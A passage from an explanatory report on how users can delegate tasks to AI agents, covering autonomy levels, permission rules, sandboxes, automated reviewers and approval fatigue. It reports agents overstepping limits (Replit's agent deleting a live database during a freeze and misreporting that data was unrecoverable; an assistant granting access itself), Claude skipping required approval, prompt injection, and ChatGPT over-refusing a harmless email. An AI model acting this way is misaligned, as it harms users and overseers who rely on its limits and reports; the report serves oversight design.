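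Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to a specific set of tools and environment, so the maker would have to renew it after adding, say, a tool that can change a database. This avoids part of the critics' objection, because the level would describe an agent in a particular setting. But a travel assistant does many things in one setting, and a single level for all of them would be too strict for searching or too lax for writing to colleagues.

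### Five questions to ask about each task

The user should first split the job into tasks with one main effect each, because a job like "arrange the trip" is too broad to assess. She can then ask five questions about each task. The questions are a rule of thumb based on research on supervisory and shared control, and nobody has tested them as a checklist.

1. *Can she undo the effect, and at what cost?* If undoing it is cheap, the program can act and she can check afterwards. If she can't undo it, the check has to come first. She should count later consequences too. Looking up a departure time changes nothing, but a wrong time can make her miss the flight.
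2. *Who bears the harm if something goes wrong?* She can risk her own money, but possible harm to others is a reason for the program to wait for her, or for her to keep the task.
3. *How fast does someone have to decide?* If there are hours to spare, the program can wait for an answer. If a person and a program both have to react continuously, as in steering, they can share control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so people can control it only through its design, testing and later monitoring.
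4. *Can the operator judge the action?* If she can't, the task needs a more knowledgeable operator. If the decision depends on something only she knows, the program can prepare it but should leave it to her.
5. *Does anyone know where the program fails?* If it fails in known places and reliably stops there, she can leave it alone in between. If it fails without warning, she should stay involved or start with tasks in which failure is cheap.

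Supervisory control suits tasks whose effects are easy to reverse, fall mainly on the user and are easy for her to check. If the effects are hard to reverse, a firm limit on the possible loss can serve instead.

Shared control suits tasks in which the user's judgement matters throughout and early correction prevents most of the harm, such as drafting an itinerary or steering a car.

Traded control is best when just one step needs the user's knowledge, password or authority. It works only if the program recognises that step and stops.

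The user should not delegate an action at all if it is irreversible, could seriously harm someone else, and depends on a judgement the program can't be trusted to make. She may also keep a harmless task because she enjoys it or wants to stay good at it. Shneiderman gives piano playing and baking as examples.

The answers sometimes conflict. Suppose cheap tickets sell out within minutes, aren't refundable, and go on sale while the traveller is in a meeting. The rush is a reason to let the assistant buy one without asking her, but the lack of a refund is a reason for it to ask first. She can settle this beforehand by allowing it to buy one ticket for at most $40, which limits her possible loss to that amount.

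### The five questions applied to the airport trip

| Task | Can she undo it? | Who bears the harm? | How soon? | Can she judge it? | Does anyone know where the program fails? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the departure time | Nothing to undo, but an error affects every later step | The traveller | Within a day | Yes, in seconds | Mostly: it may read an old email | Supervisory: it shows her the flight number and date it found |
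| Compare trains and draft the itinerary | Yes | The traveller | Within a day | Yes | Partly: it may misjudge her preferences | Shared: she strikes out trains while it searches |
| Buy the $30 train ticket | Perhaps, for a fee | The traveller | Within hours | Yes | Mostly: it may get the date or number of tickets wrong | Supervisory, with a $40 limit that the harness enforces |
| Log in to the bank | Not if a thief uses her password first | The traveller | Within minutes | Yes, if she knows the bank's real page | No: a fake page may fool it | Traded: she logs in, then hands back control |
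| Cancel the overlapping meeting | No | Her colleagues and the traveller | Before Friday | Yes, and probably only she can | No: it can't tell how much the meeting matters | No delegation: it points out the clash and leaves the decision to her |

The assistant's level of automation varies by task. On the ten-level scale, buying the ticket is at level 7, provided the assistant sends the user the receipt. The decision about the meeting is at level 1 because the assistant leaves it to her, though it helps at an earlier stage by finding the clash.

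The choices depend on the people and tools involved. If the traveller's office manager operates the assistant, he can check the ticket as well as she can, but he may not know whether the meeting can move. If the train company introduces free cancellation, buying the ticket needs fewer safeguards. If the assistant gains access to her employer's bank account, a bad purchase could also harm her employer, and she may need her employer's permission to delegate purchases.

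### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that people should always keep some control. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond constraints people set in advance.

A review of research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports considered how agents affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. It concluded that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Small errors build up over many steps, and actions that are harmless individually can do damage in combination. An agent that uses a computer as a person does can delete files or pay with a stored credit card without triggering an alarm. At lower levels of autonomy, developers can limit the damage by deciding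 which code the agent may use, for example by blocking contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in ways the developers did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the mistake. The case supports human control where a mistake would be catastrophic, but the people who caught this one had independent evidence to check. Someone who sees only the agent's own account of its work is much less able to catch a mistake.

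The review identifies ways agents can cause harm but doesn't measure how often they do. It also finds that some benefits, such as efficiency and the range of help an agent can give, grow with autonomy. The case for a ban therefore depends on the judgement that the final step, to full autonomy, adds no clear benefit. Supporters of full autonomy reply that such systems could teach us about human intelligence, make up for human error and help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over an AI that could do all this. Their answer is persuasive because none of these benefits obviously depends on removing the last human control.

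Requiring a person to approve every step has its own problems. If a task takes 100 actions and the user spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 25 minutes. If only three of the actions could do real harm, she could spend about eight minutes on each of those instead. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest may approve actions without thinking. They add that a user may introduce errors when the material is too complex for her to understand, but they don't cite a measured case.

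Airbags and pacemakers show that a machine can be safe without a person approving each action. But an airbag does one thing, under conditions that engineers can test thoroughly, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. The safety of these devices is a reason to automate narrow actions without approval, but it is little evidence that an agent can safely be left to pursue an open-ended goal.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues favour agents with clear boundaries and reliable overrides, but do not ask for approval of every step. Feng and colleagues keep an off switch even for a user who only observes, and accept that the risks of agents at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a possible exception for agents in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

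A ban would also need a clearer definition of full autonomy. Suppose one agent works for a week in a sealed simulation without human input, and another asks before every purchase but can rewrite the code that enforces its spending limit. Feng and colleagues would put the first at their highest level and the second one level lower. Only the second is fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, at least while the first stays sealed. The second is probably more dangerous, so lawmakers should consider whether an agent can change its own limits as well as how often it asks for approval.

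Their table of agent levels uses an even broader definition, which counts any system that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. That would include coding agents that millions of people already use, even when they run inside a sandbox. A ban based on this definition would cover many ordinary tools and miss some risky ones. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn money by itself similar in risk to one that first needs a single click from its user.

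## Setting limits before the program starts

Once the traveller has decided what to leave to her assistant, she needs limits that enforce those decisions while she isn't watching. A language model can receive a clear instruction and still propose an action that breaks it, so something outside the model has to block that action.

### Six kinds of limit

| What it restricts | A limit for the travel assistant | What it leaves open |
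|---|---|---|
| Tools | It can read the calendar but not change it | It could still ask the organiser by email to cancel the meeting |
| Data | It can read mail from the airline and no other mail | It could pass on the passport number in the airline's email |
| Recipients | It can write only to the traveller | It could leave something important out of its message to her |
| Spending | It can spend $40 on the trip | It could spend the $40 on the wrong train |
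| Time | It can buy tickets until 6 p.m. on Thursday | It could buy a bad ticket at 5:59 |
| Place of execution | It runs on a separate server that can't reach her laptop | It could still act through her mail and bank accounts |

Each limit leaves a gap that another can close. An assistant that can read all the traveller's mail but write only to her can't forward that mail to a stranger. This helps protect her against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in an email or web page that it will read. According to *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's help page for its office-work agent, such an attack requires an agent that both reads material from outside the sources the user trusts and can do something harmful. The traveller can hardly prevent strangers from emailing her, so it is more practical to limit whom the assistant can write to and what it can spend.

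### From a wish to a working rule

Limiting an agent takes three steps. Someone states the limit, a person or program translates it into a rule the system can apply, and a mechanism enforces the rule when the agent acts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses these steps to compare 21 research systems that let individual users set permissions.

Suppose the traveller types "don't spend more than $40". A model might translate this into a rule that rejects any single payment above $40. The assistant could then buy a $30 train ticket, a $35 taxi ride and a $25 lounge pass, spending $90 in total even though the rule was perfectly enforced. Her limit would also fail if the model translated it correctly but nobody connected the rule to the payment tool.

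Some systems let users set limits by choosing from a short menu, such as "always", "once" or "never", as phone apps do. A menu is easy to use but can't express "up to $40, before Thursday evening". Ordinary language can express nearly anything, but the system has to translate it. AgentSpec, one of the research systems, lets users write rules in program code, which few travellers will do. Five of the 21 systems have a model predict suitable rules from the user's request and the circumstances instead of asking her for them. This saves her effort, but a model that misunderstands what she wants may also predict the wrong limits.

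A limit is safest when the user chooses the setting directly, because the system can apply it exactly, without translation. If a model translates the user's instruction into a rule, the user should see the rule before it takes effect. The traveller would probably have noticed the mistake if the assistant had shown her "at most $40 per payment".

### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies. Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run business-software companies. According to SaaStr, he had repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

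Lemkin had not realised that Replit's apps at the time used one database for both experiments and live data. After some of its queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands on the database. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit offered no setting to enforce it. The agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

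Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). He also promised better backups and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it only through a read-only copy. This limit does not depend on how the model responds to a warning.

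Even with this separation, the agent can affect live data in two ways. First, when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the live database, which can include deleting a column. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on whether she understands what she is approving. Second, if an app uses a database from another company, that database's safety depends on whether the agent can get a password that allows changes.

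SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The mode lets a user discuss ideas without risk to her code, but she presumably has to leave it to make even a small change. A proper freeze would let her unlock one file and keep the rest locked.

### Code, sandboxes and automated reviewers

A system can enforce a rule with separate code that checks each of the assistant's tool calls against the rule. If the rule caps payments at $40, the code rejects a $45 payment, however persuasive the assistant's reasons are. The same call always gets the same result, so the maker can test the rule in advance. But the code ignores anything the rule leaves out. If the cap is the only rule, the code would let the assistant spend $25 on a lounge pass.

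Such code is hardest to bypass when it is part of the service that carries out the action. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an office assistant meant to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends giving the agent a connection that can only check who has access, and leaving changes to a separate service whose password the agent never sees. The traveller could similarly give her assistant a prepaid card with $40 on it, which would limit its spending even if the harness had a fault.

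Cowork relies partly on a sandbox, a temporary environment that Anthropic creates on its own servers for each session and removes when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach the user's home or company network, and a faulty script running there can't damage the user's laptop directly. But Anthropic warns that isolation doesn't limit what the agent reads or does through connected accounts. For example, the user's colleagues would receive an email sent from the sandbox like any other.

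If she also lets Cowork operate her computer by clicking and typing, it can use any app she has approved to change or delete files outside the folders she has connected. Cowork normally asks before it permanently deletes a file, but it doesn't ask when it works this way.

An automated reviewer can catch actions that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, it might flag a yearly lounge membership as having little to do with catching a train. But the reviewer is usually a language model too, so it may assess the same call inconsistently, and text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. A reviewer can also be too strict. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that imitated a common prompt injection, it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks, even though the request came from its users.

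In Cowork's automatic mode, the automated reviewer doesn't screen tools from connected services that the user has set to "always allow", unless the service has marked the tool as destructive. Someone who chooses "always allow" to avoid being interrupted may not realise that they are also giving up this check.

The traveller should therefore have separate code enforce any limit she can express as a number, a date or a list, and use a reviewer for the rest. The reviewer should be able to block an action the code allows, but not approve one the code has blocked.

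### Rules for the airport trip

On Wednesday the traveller could give her assistant these rules:

| Action | Rule | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Allow | Only messages from the airline |
| Read the calendar | Allow | Only Friday |
| Buy a train ticket to the airport | Allow | One purchase for one passenger, at most $40 including fees, before 6 p.m. on Thursday |
| Give anyone her passport number | Ask | |
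| Write to other people | Ask | |
| Change the calendar | Never | |
| Change the flight | Never | |
| Buy a membership or subscription | Never | |
| Anything else | Ask | |

The rules allow all three actions the task requires and block all three kinds of overreach. The last row covers whatever she didn't foresee.

Sometimes an action falls under two rules. Suppose the travel site sells the ticket for $28 but requires a passport number. The purchase falls under "allow" and the passport number under "ask". If the strictest rule applies, with "never" the strictest and "allow" the least strict, the assistant has to ask. If the site sells the ticket only in a $38 bundle with a trial membership, "never" applies and the assistant has to look elsewhere, even though the price is below her cap.

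Letting the strictest rule win makes exceptions harder to write. If the traveller adds a rule to ask before any purchase, it will override her permission to buy the train ticket without asking. She would have to write "ask before any *other* purchase". Letting the most specific rule win would make exceptions easier to write, but a careless exception could then allow something she meant to ban. When the strictest rule wins, a badly written rule usually leads to an unnecessary question or a missed bargain, and both are less harmful than a purchase she didn't want.

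The permission to buy the ticket is valid for one purchase. It could work like this, in a version of the design that Vuppala proposes for office assistants:

1. The traveller approves a record that names the assistant, her account, the journey, one passenger and the $40 maximum.
2. The harness stores the record where the assistant can't edit it.
3. When the assistant proposes a purchase, the harness compares it with the record. A different journey or a price above $40 needs a new approval.
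4. The harness marks the permission as used when it sends the order, so it will reject a second order.
5. If the assistant hasn't bought a ticket by 6 p.m. on Thursday, the permission expires.

A spending cap can't replace the limit of one purchase. If tickets cost $18, the assistant could buy two for $36 without exceeding the cap. The limit of one passenger is also necessary, because a single order could contain both tickets.

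A broken connection is harder to deal with because the site may take the payment but its confirmation may never arrive. If the assistant orders again, the traveller could pay twice, and if the harness blocks every further attempt, she may have no ticket. In Biometric Update, Vuppala suggests that the receiving system recognise an identical retry and return the original reference number instead of creating a second order, which requires the travel site's cooperation. He illustrates the design with a hypothetical employee and gives no measurements, so it is unclear how well it works in practice.

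The assistant must not be able to approve its own requests or loosen its own rules. Otherwise, it could override the "never" rules. For risky actions, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the assistant can't produce, such as a fingerprint.

### Who may override whom

The maker, the user's organisation and the user may all set rules for the same agent. Applying the strictest rule works here too. The maker sets the outer limits, which the organisation and the user can narrow but not widen. If the traveller's employer lets its staff's assistants spend $200 on a trip, her own cap of $40 still applies. If the employer forbids purchases, her assistant may not buy a ticket even if she has allowed it.

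A program's maker can set limits that the user cannot lift. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, the company's browser agent may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files, even with the user's permission. It could find the right train for the traveller but not buy the ticket. The guide does not explain whether separate code or the model's training enforces these bans. An organisation relying on them should ask Anthropic, because training alone does not guarantee that the model will comply.

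Anthropic lets the owners of an organisation's account set each tool of a connected service to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked" for everyone, and members can't override the setting. Large customers can also set limits for particular roles, in which case the stricter of the two settings applies. By default, Claude asks before it shares, moves or bins a file in Google Drive. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that owners decide whether members may turn these questions off.

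The user normally has a say before the agent gets any access. Anthropic describes three steps: the organisation adds the service, an owner makes it available to the member's group, and the member connects her own account. Claude then has the same access as the member, so it can't open a file that she couldn't open herself. However, an organisation can authorise a service once for all its members, who then get the connection automatically when they log in. A custom connection that uses a shared password can also reach everything that password opens, including things an individual member couldn't open.

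The maker of an agent can't set all the limits, because users want different things. Michael and Roesner describe a maker that lets its agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel agency and too lax for someone who never wants the agent to send her passport details. For a customer-service agent, the business has to set the outer limits, since one customer could otherwise use the agent against the others.

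None of these arrangements protects the user much against the company that supplies the agent. Only one of the 21 research systems, GAAP, treats that company as a possible threat. A Cowork user has to trust Anthropic with every local file the agent opens in a cloud session, because Anthropic's servers process it.

### What researchers have built and what companies sell

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the research systems: low effort for the user, formal rules (whose meaning is mathematically precise) and deterministic enforcement (which gives the same answer every time). Some formal systems, for example, label data as private or public and block any transfer of private data to a public tool. Twelve of the 21 systems kept the user's effort low, eleven had formal rules and twelve enforced their rules deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieved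 all three.

Michael and Roesner's conclusion may be slightly too harsh, because their own lists place one system, FORGE, in all three groups. Users write its rules in ordinary language, a model translates them into a formal language, and separate code enforces the result. They don't explain what FORGE lacks. But even a user of FORGE depends on the model to translate her rules correctly, and none of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. The word "deterministic" can also be too reassuring. They apply it to three systems that ask the user to decide. Such a system always follows her answer, but she may answer the same question differently when she is tired.

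Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. In those two, a user who realises halfway through a long task that she has allowed too much would have to end the session before changing the permission.

The researchers also tested five commercial products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat mode and its agent mode. Users could generally change their settings more easily than in the research systems. But they often had to choose between answering many prompts and relying on automatic decisions that they could barely see or influence:

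- ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail freely, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.
- Codex had an automated reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all tools at once.
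- Claude offered "needs approval" for each tool but sometimes decided for itself that approval was unnecessary. With this setting on, it created an email draft without asking, and its log recorded that the action required no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and told Anthropic about it on 2 July.
- Cowork users could not withdraw a permission to read or delete files in a folder from the session in which they had granted it. If they reopened an old session, the permission was still there. The researchers found no way to remove it except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

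Michael and Roesner could observe what these closed products did but not how they worked inside. The products also change quickly, and the Claude findings were partly out of date within six months. The findings on Codex and ChatGPT may be as well.

By December 2026, Anthropic's help pages described how to make Claude ask before each use of a particular tool from a connected service. This should close the gap that Michael and Roesner found in "needs approval", but confirming that would take another test like theirs. The setting matters more now because Claude can do more. In the test, it only created a draft, but since July organisations have been able to let it send email and manage calendars through Microsoft 365, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

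On most individual plans, new Cowork tasks have run on Anthropic's servers since October, while tasks that users had already started on their own computers continue to run on those computers. Anthropic states that Cowork checks every use of a local file against the user's permissions. It does not explain on its safety page whether a user can now withdraw an old session's access to a folder. A user can test this by removing a folder from Cowork, reopening an old session and asking the agent to read a harmless file in that folder. Anthropic also advises giving the agent its own working folder, which limits the damage if the user can't withdraw access.

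### Can a language model sort the tools?

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the system can identify the tools that delete things. An agent may have hundreds of tools from different suppliers, and a name like "sync records" doesn't show whether a tool deletes old entries. Somebody has to sort the tools into categories that the rules can refer to.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether a language model can do this. The paper begins with the case of an agent that started deleting a researcher's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent discovers a new tool, a model reads the tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels what the tool can do, such as spend, send or delete. The program stores these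 labels and, each time the agent calls the tool, applies the user's "allow", "ask" and "never" rules for them. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. If no rule matches, or if the model's confidence in its label is below 0.6, the user must decide.

The model labels each tool rather than each call. It can label a tool as one that spends money, but the label is the same whether the agent is about to spend $30 or $3,000, so a spending cap still needs code that checks the amount.

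Three people independently labelled 120 tools. Yan used 20 of them to improve the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. It matched the human labels on a tool's main action in 90% of cases, but matched the full set of labels in only 69%. A "never delete" rule depends on the full set, because a tool that mainly updates records may also be able to delete them. The test tools were deliberately chosen to include ambiguous and risky ones, so the model may do better on an ordinary selection.

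The model did better than simpler methods. On all 120 tools, it found the right main action in 90% of cases, compared with 78.3% for searching the tools' names and descriptions for words such as "delete".

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user let fewer forbidden tools run unchecked (11%) but stopped more harmless ones unnecessarily (7%).

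Suppose a company connects 400 tools, 100 of which can delete something, and forbids deletion. If these rates applied, this would happen:

| | Deleting tools that run unchecked | Harmless tools stopped unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| The model's labels alone | 14 of 100 | 12 of 300 |
| Doubtful cases go to the user | 11 of 100 | 21 of 300 |

The company would stop three additional dangerous tools but cause nine more unnecessary interruptions. That may be worthwhile if a deletion could ruin the business, but 11 dangerous tools would still run unchecked because the model misclassified them with high confidence. Only 3 of the 120 tools in the test fell below the confidence threshold. A higher threshold would send more cases to the user, but it would help only if the model's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores.

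Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time. Storing the labels prevents a tool's treatment from changing between calls, but the program will then repeat a wrong label until somebody corrects it.

Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The test used ordinary descriptions, but a dishonest supplier could describe a tool that deletes files as one that tidies them. Even accurate labels would leave some decisions for later, since the people in Yan's separate user study answered "ask" for most of their rules.

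A company can make the method safer by having a person check the labels of any tool that might spend, send or delete. Yan did this for the user study, where the researchers fixed the category of every action in advance. The company needs to repeat the check only when the supplier changes the tool. For the most dangerous actions, it should also withhold the password or account the tool would need, so that the tool can't carry them out even if a label is wrong.

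## Deciding when the program must ask, and who should answer

An "ask" rule only postpones a decision, because somebody still has to judge the action when the prompt appears. That person may be busy, tired or unable to tell whether the action is safe. Every question also takes time. An agent should therefore ask when the benefit of an answer is likely to outweigh the time spent getting it, and the question should go to whoever is most likely to catch a mistake.

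### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an action is harmful with probability *p*, and the harm would cost *L*. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of harmful actions reduces it to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the check itself costs *c*. Checking pays when the saving exceeds the cost:

**p × d × L > c**

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $2,000, perhaps because someone has to recreate deleted files, the expected loss is $2 per action. In an experiment described below, Anthropic found that people caught 13.6% of harmful actions and its automated reviewer caught 89%. At those rates, a person's check would save $0.27 per action on average, and an automated check would save $1.78. If a person's time is worth $60 an hour, a 15-second check costs $0.25, slightly less than it saves, but a 20-second check costs $0.33,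 more than it saves.

Automated checks are far cheaper. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) measured a cost of $0.46 per thousand checks for one model, with a typical delay of 0.12 seconds. At that price, a check that catches 89% of harmful actions would be worth running even if only one action in a million were harmful.

The rule leaves out several things, including the cost of refusing harmless actions. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them and each refusal wastes $10 of somebody's time, the refusals cost about $0.50 per action, which is more than the weaker reviewer saves. A strict reviewer can look excellent if nobody counts these errors. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), one automated reviewer blocked every forbidden effect but also rejected legitimate requests in every run.

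Another consideration is delay, since a cheap fare may sell out while the assistant waits for an answer. A third is accountability. An employer may want a named person to approve each payment, even if that person catches few errors, so that someone has to answer for the decision. But as Ben Green warned, naming a person who can't do the check well mainly gives the employer someone to blame.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

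When a user seems to want something done, a program can do it, ask her first or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed choosing the option with the highest expected value. He illustrated the idea with LookOut, an email assistant that helped people schedule meetings.

Suppose the travel assistant has bought a ticket and thinks its user might prefer an earlier train. The options could be worth this much to her:

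| | She wants the earlier train | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the ticket | Gain of $10 | Loss of $40 |
| Ask her | Gain of $8 | Loss of $2 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

If *q* is the probability that she wants the exchange, asking is worth 8*q* − 2(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 20%. Exchanging the ticket at once is worth 10*q* − 40(1 − *q*), which exceeds the value of asking once *q* is above 95%. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 95%, and act above 95%. If an unwanted exchange cost her $400, the threshold for acting without asking would rise to 99.5%.

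The moment of asking matters too. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message, because the user needed time to read it.

As in shared control, the method fails when the program is confident but wrong about what the user wants.

### When the answer comes late

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) pointed out that an agent waiting for an answer can hold up everyone who depends on it. Suppose the travel assistant would pick the wrong train 5% of the time, and each mistake costs $30. Deciding alone then costs $1.50 on average. If fares are rising by $6 an hour, waiting 15 minutes also costs $1.50. Even if the traveller always gives the right answer, the assistant should ask her only if the expected wait is under 15 minutes.

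Many early systems handed a decision to a person once and then waited. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri and colleagues proposed planning a whole sequence instead. The agent can give the decision to someone, take it back, or change its arrangements with others to gain time. For the train, the sequence might be:

1. At 10:00 the assistant asks the traveller whether to buy a $28 ticket.
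2. At 10:10, if she hasn't answered, it places a free one-hour hold on the ticket.
3. At 10:40 it asks her office manager, provided she has allowed him to decide.
4. At 11:05, just before the hold expires, it buys the ticket if her standing rules permit the purchase, and otherwise lets the hold lapse.

The designer has to choose what the program does if nobody answers. Buying a cheap ticket may be a reasonable default, but the program should never treat silence as permission to cancel a meeting.

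### People approve nearly everything

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%.

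The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse. A user who rejects a plan often wants a different approach and may not have noticed any danger. Still, a plan is easier to read than a command and covers many actions at once, so it is probably better to ask her to review plans than individual commands.

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Without an automated reviewer, these people's commands would often run with no review.

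This decline in care as prompts accumulate is called approval fatigue, and something similar may happen when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved, or they may have learned which parts needed checking.

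### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

To measure how many dangerous actions people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command couldn't run, so approving it did no damage.

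The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused. Adding the human check to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

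Asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe, as Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Suppose a user faces 100 prompts, one of them for a harmful action, and catches 17% of harmful actions in the first half and 5% in the second. On average, she has an 11% chance of catching it. If the harness asks only about the ten actions it rates riskiest, her catch rate should stay near 17%, but she can catch the harmful action only if it is among the ten. She does better with ten prompts if they include it at least 65% of the time. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found, in a simulation that assumed people tire, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

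Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. The model rated 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

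### How much weight the results can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product, although an outside company recruited the testers and recorded their answers. The gap is still too large to dismiss easily. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch 41%, less than half of what the automated reviewer caught.

Developers might well do better than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment, because developers know which files matter and have to live with the damage. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which is probably the easiest case for a program that judges commands by their text. The experiment doesn't show how well such a program handles commands the user may or may not want.

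The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model's grades can also be wrong. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. If blocked attempts tend to trigger a flag, the auto-mode group would include more sessions where nothing harmful happened, and its percentage would be lower for that reason alone.

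Anthropic nevertheless found the results strong enough to make auto mode the default. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen another setting. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

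### How the automated reviewer works

Auto mode doesn't review everything an agent does. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. Actions that only read, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, go ahead without review. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
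3. Most other actions, such as commands, web requests and calls to connected services, go to a language model. It first answers yes or no without explaining itself, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the user has to step in.

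The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve something. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps out instructions hidden in a web page or file, but also facts it might need. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some more facts, such as whether the place where the agent is trying to upload code is public.

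Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced auto mode:

| Actions tested | Error | First answer only | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all wrong refusals but lets more harmful actions through. In the example with a $2 expected loss per action, the extra misses cost about $0.21 per action, but the reviewer wrongly blocks about eight fewer actions in every hundred. The second look is therefore worthwhile if a wrong refusal costs more than about $2.60. A wrong refusal often costs less than that, because the agent tries another way. But if the reviewer blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, an agent would reach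 the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to step in again.

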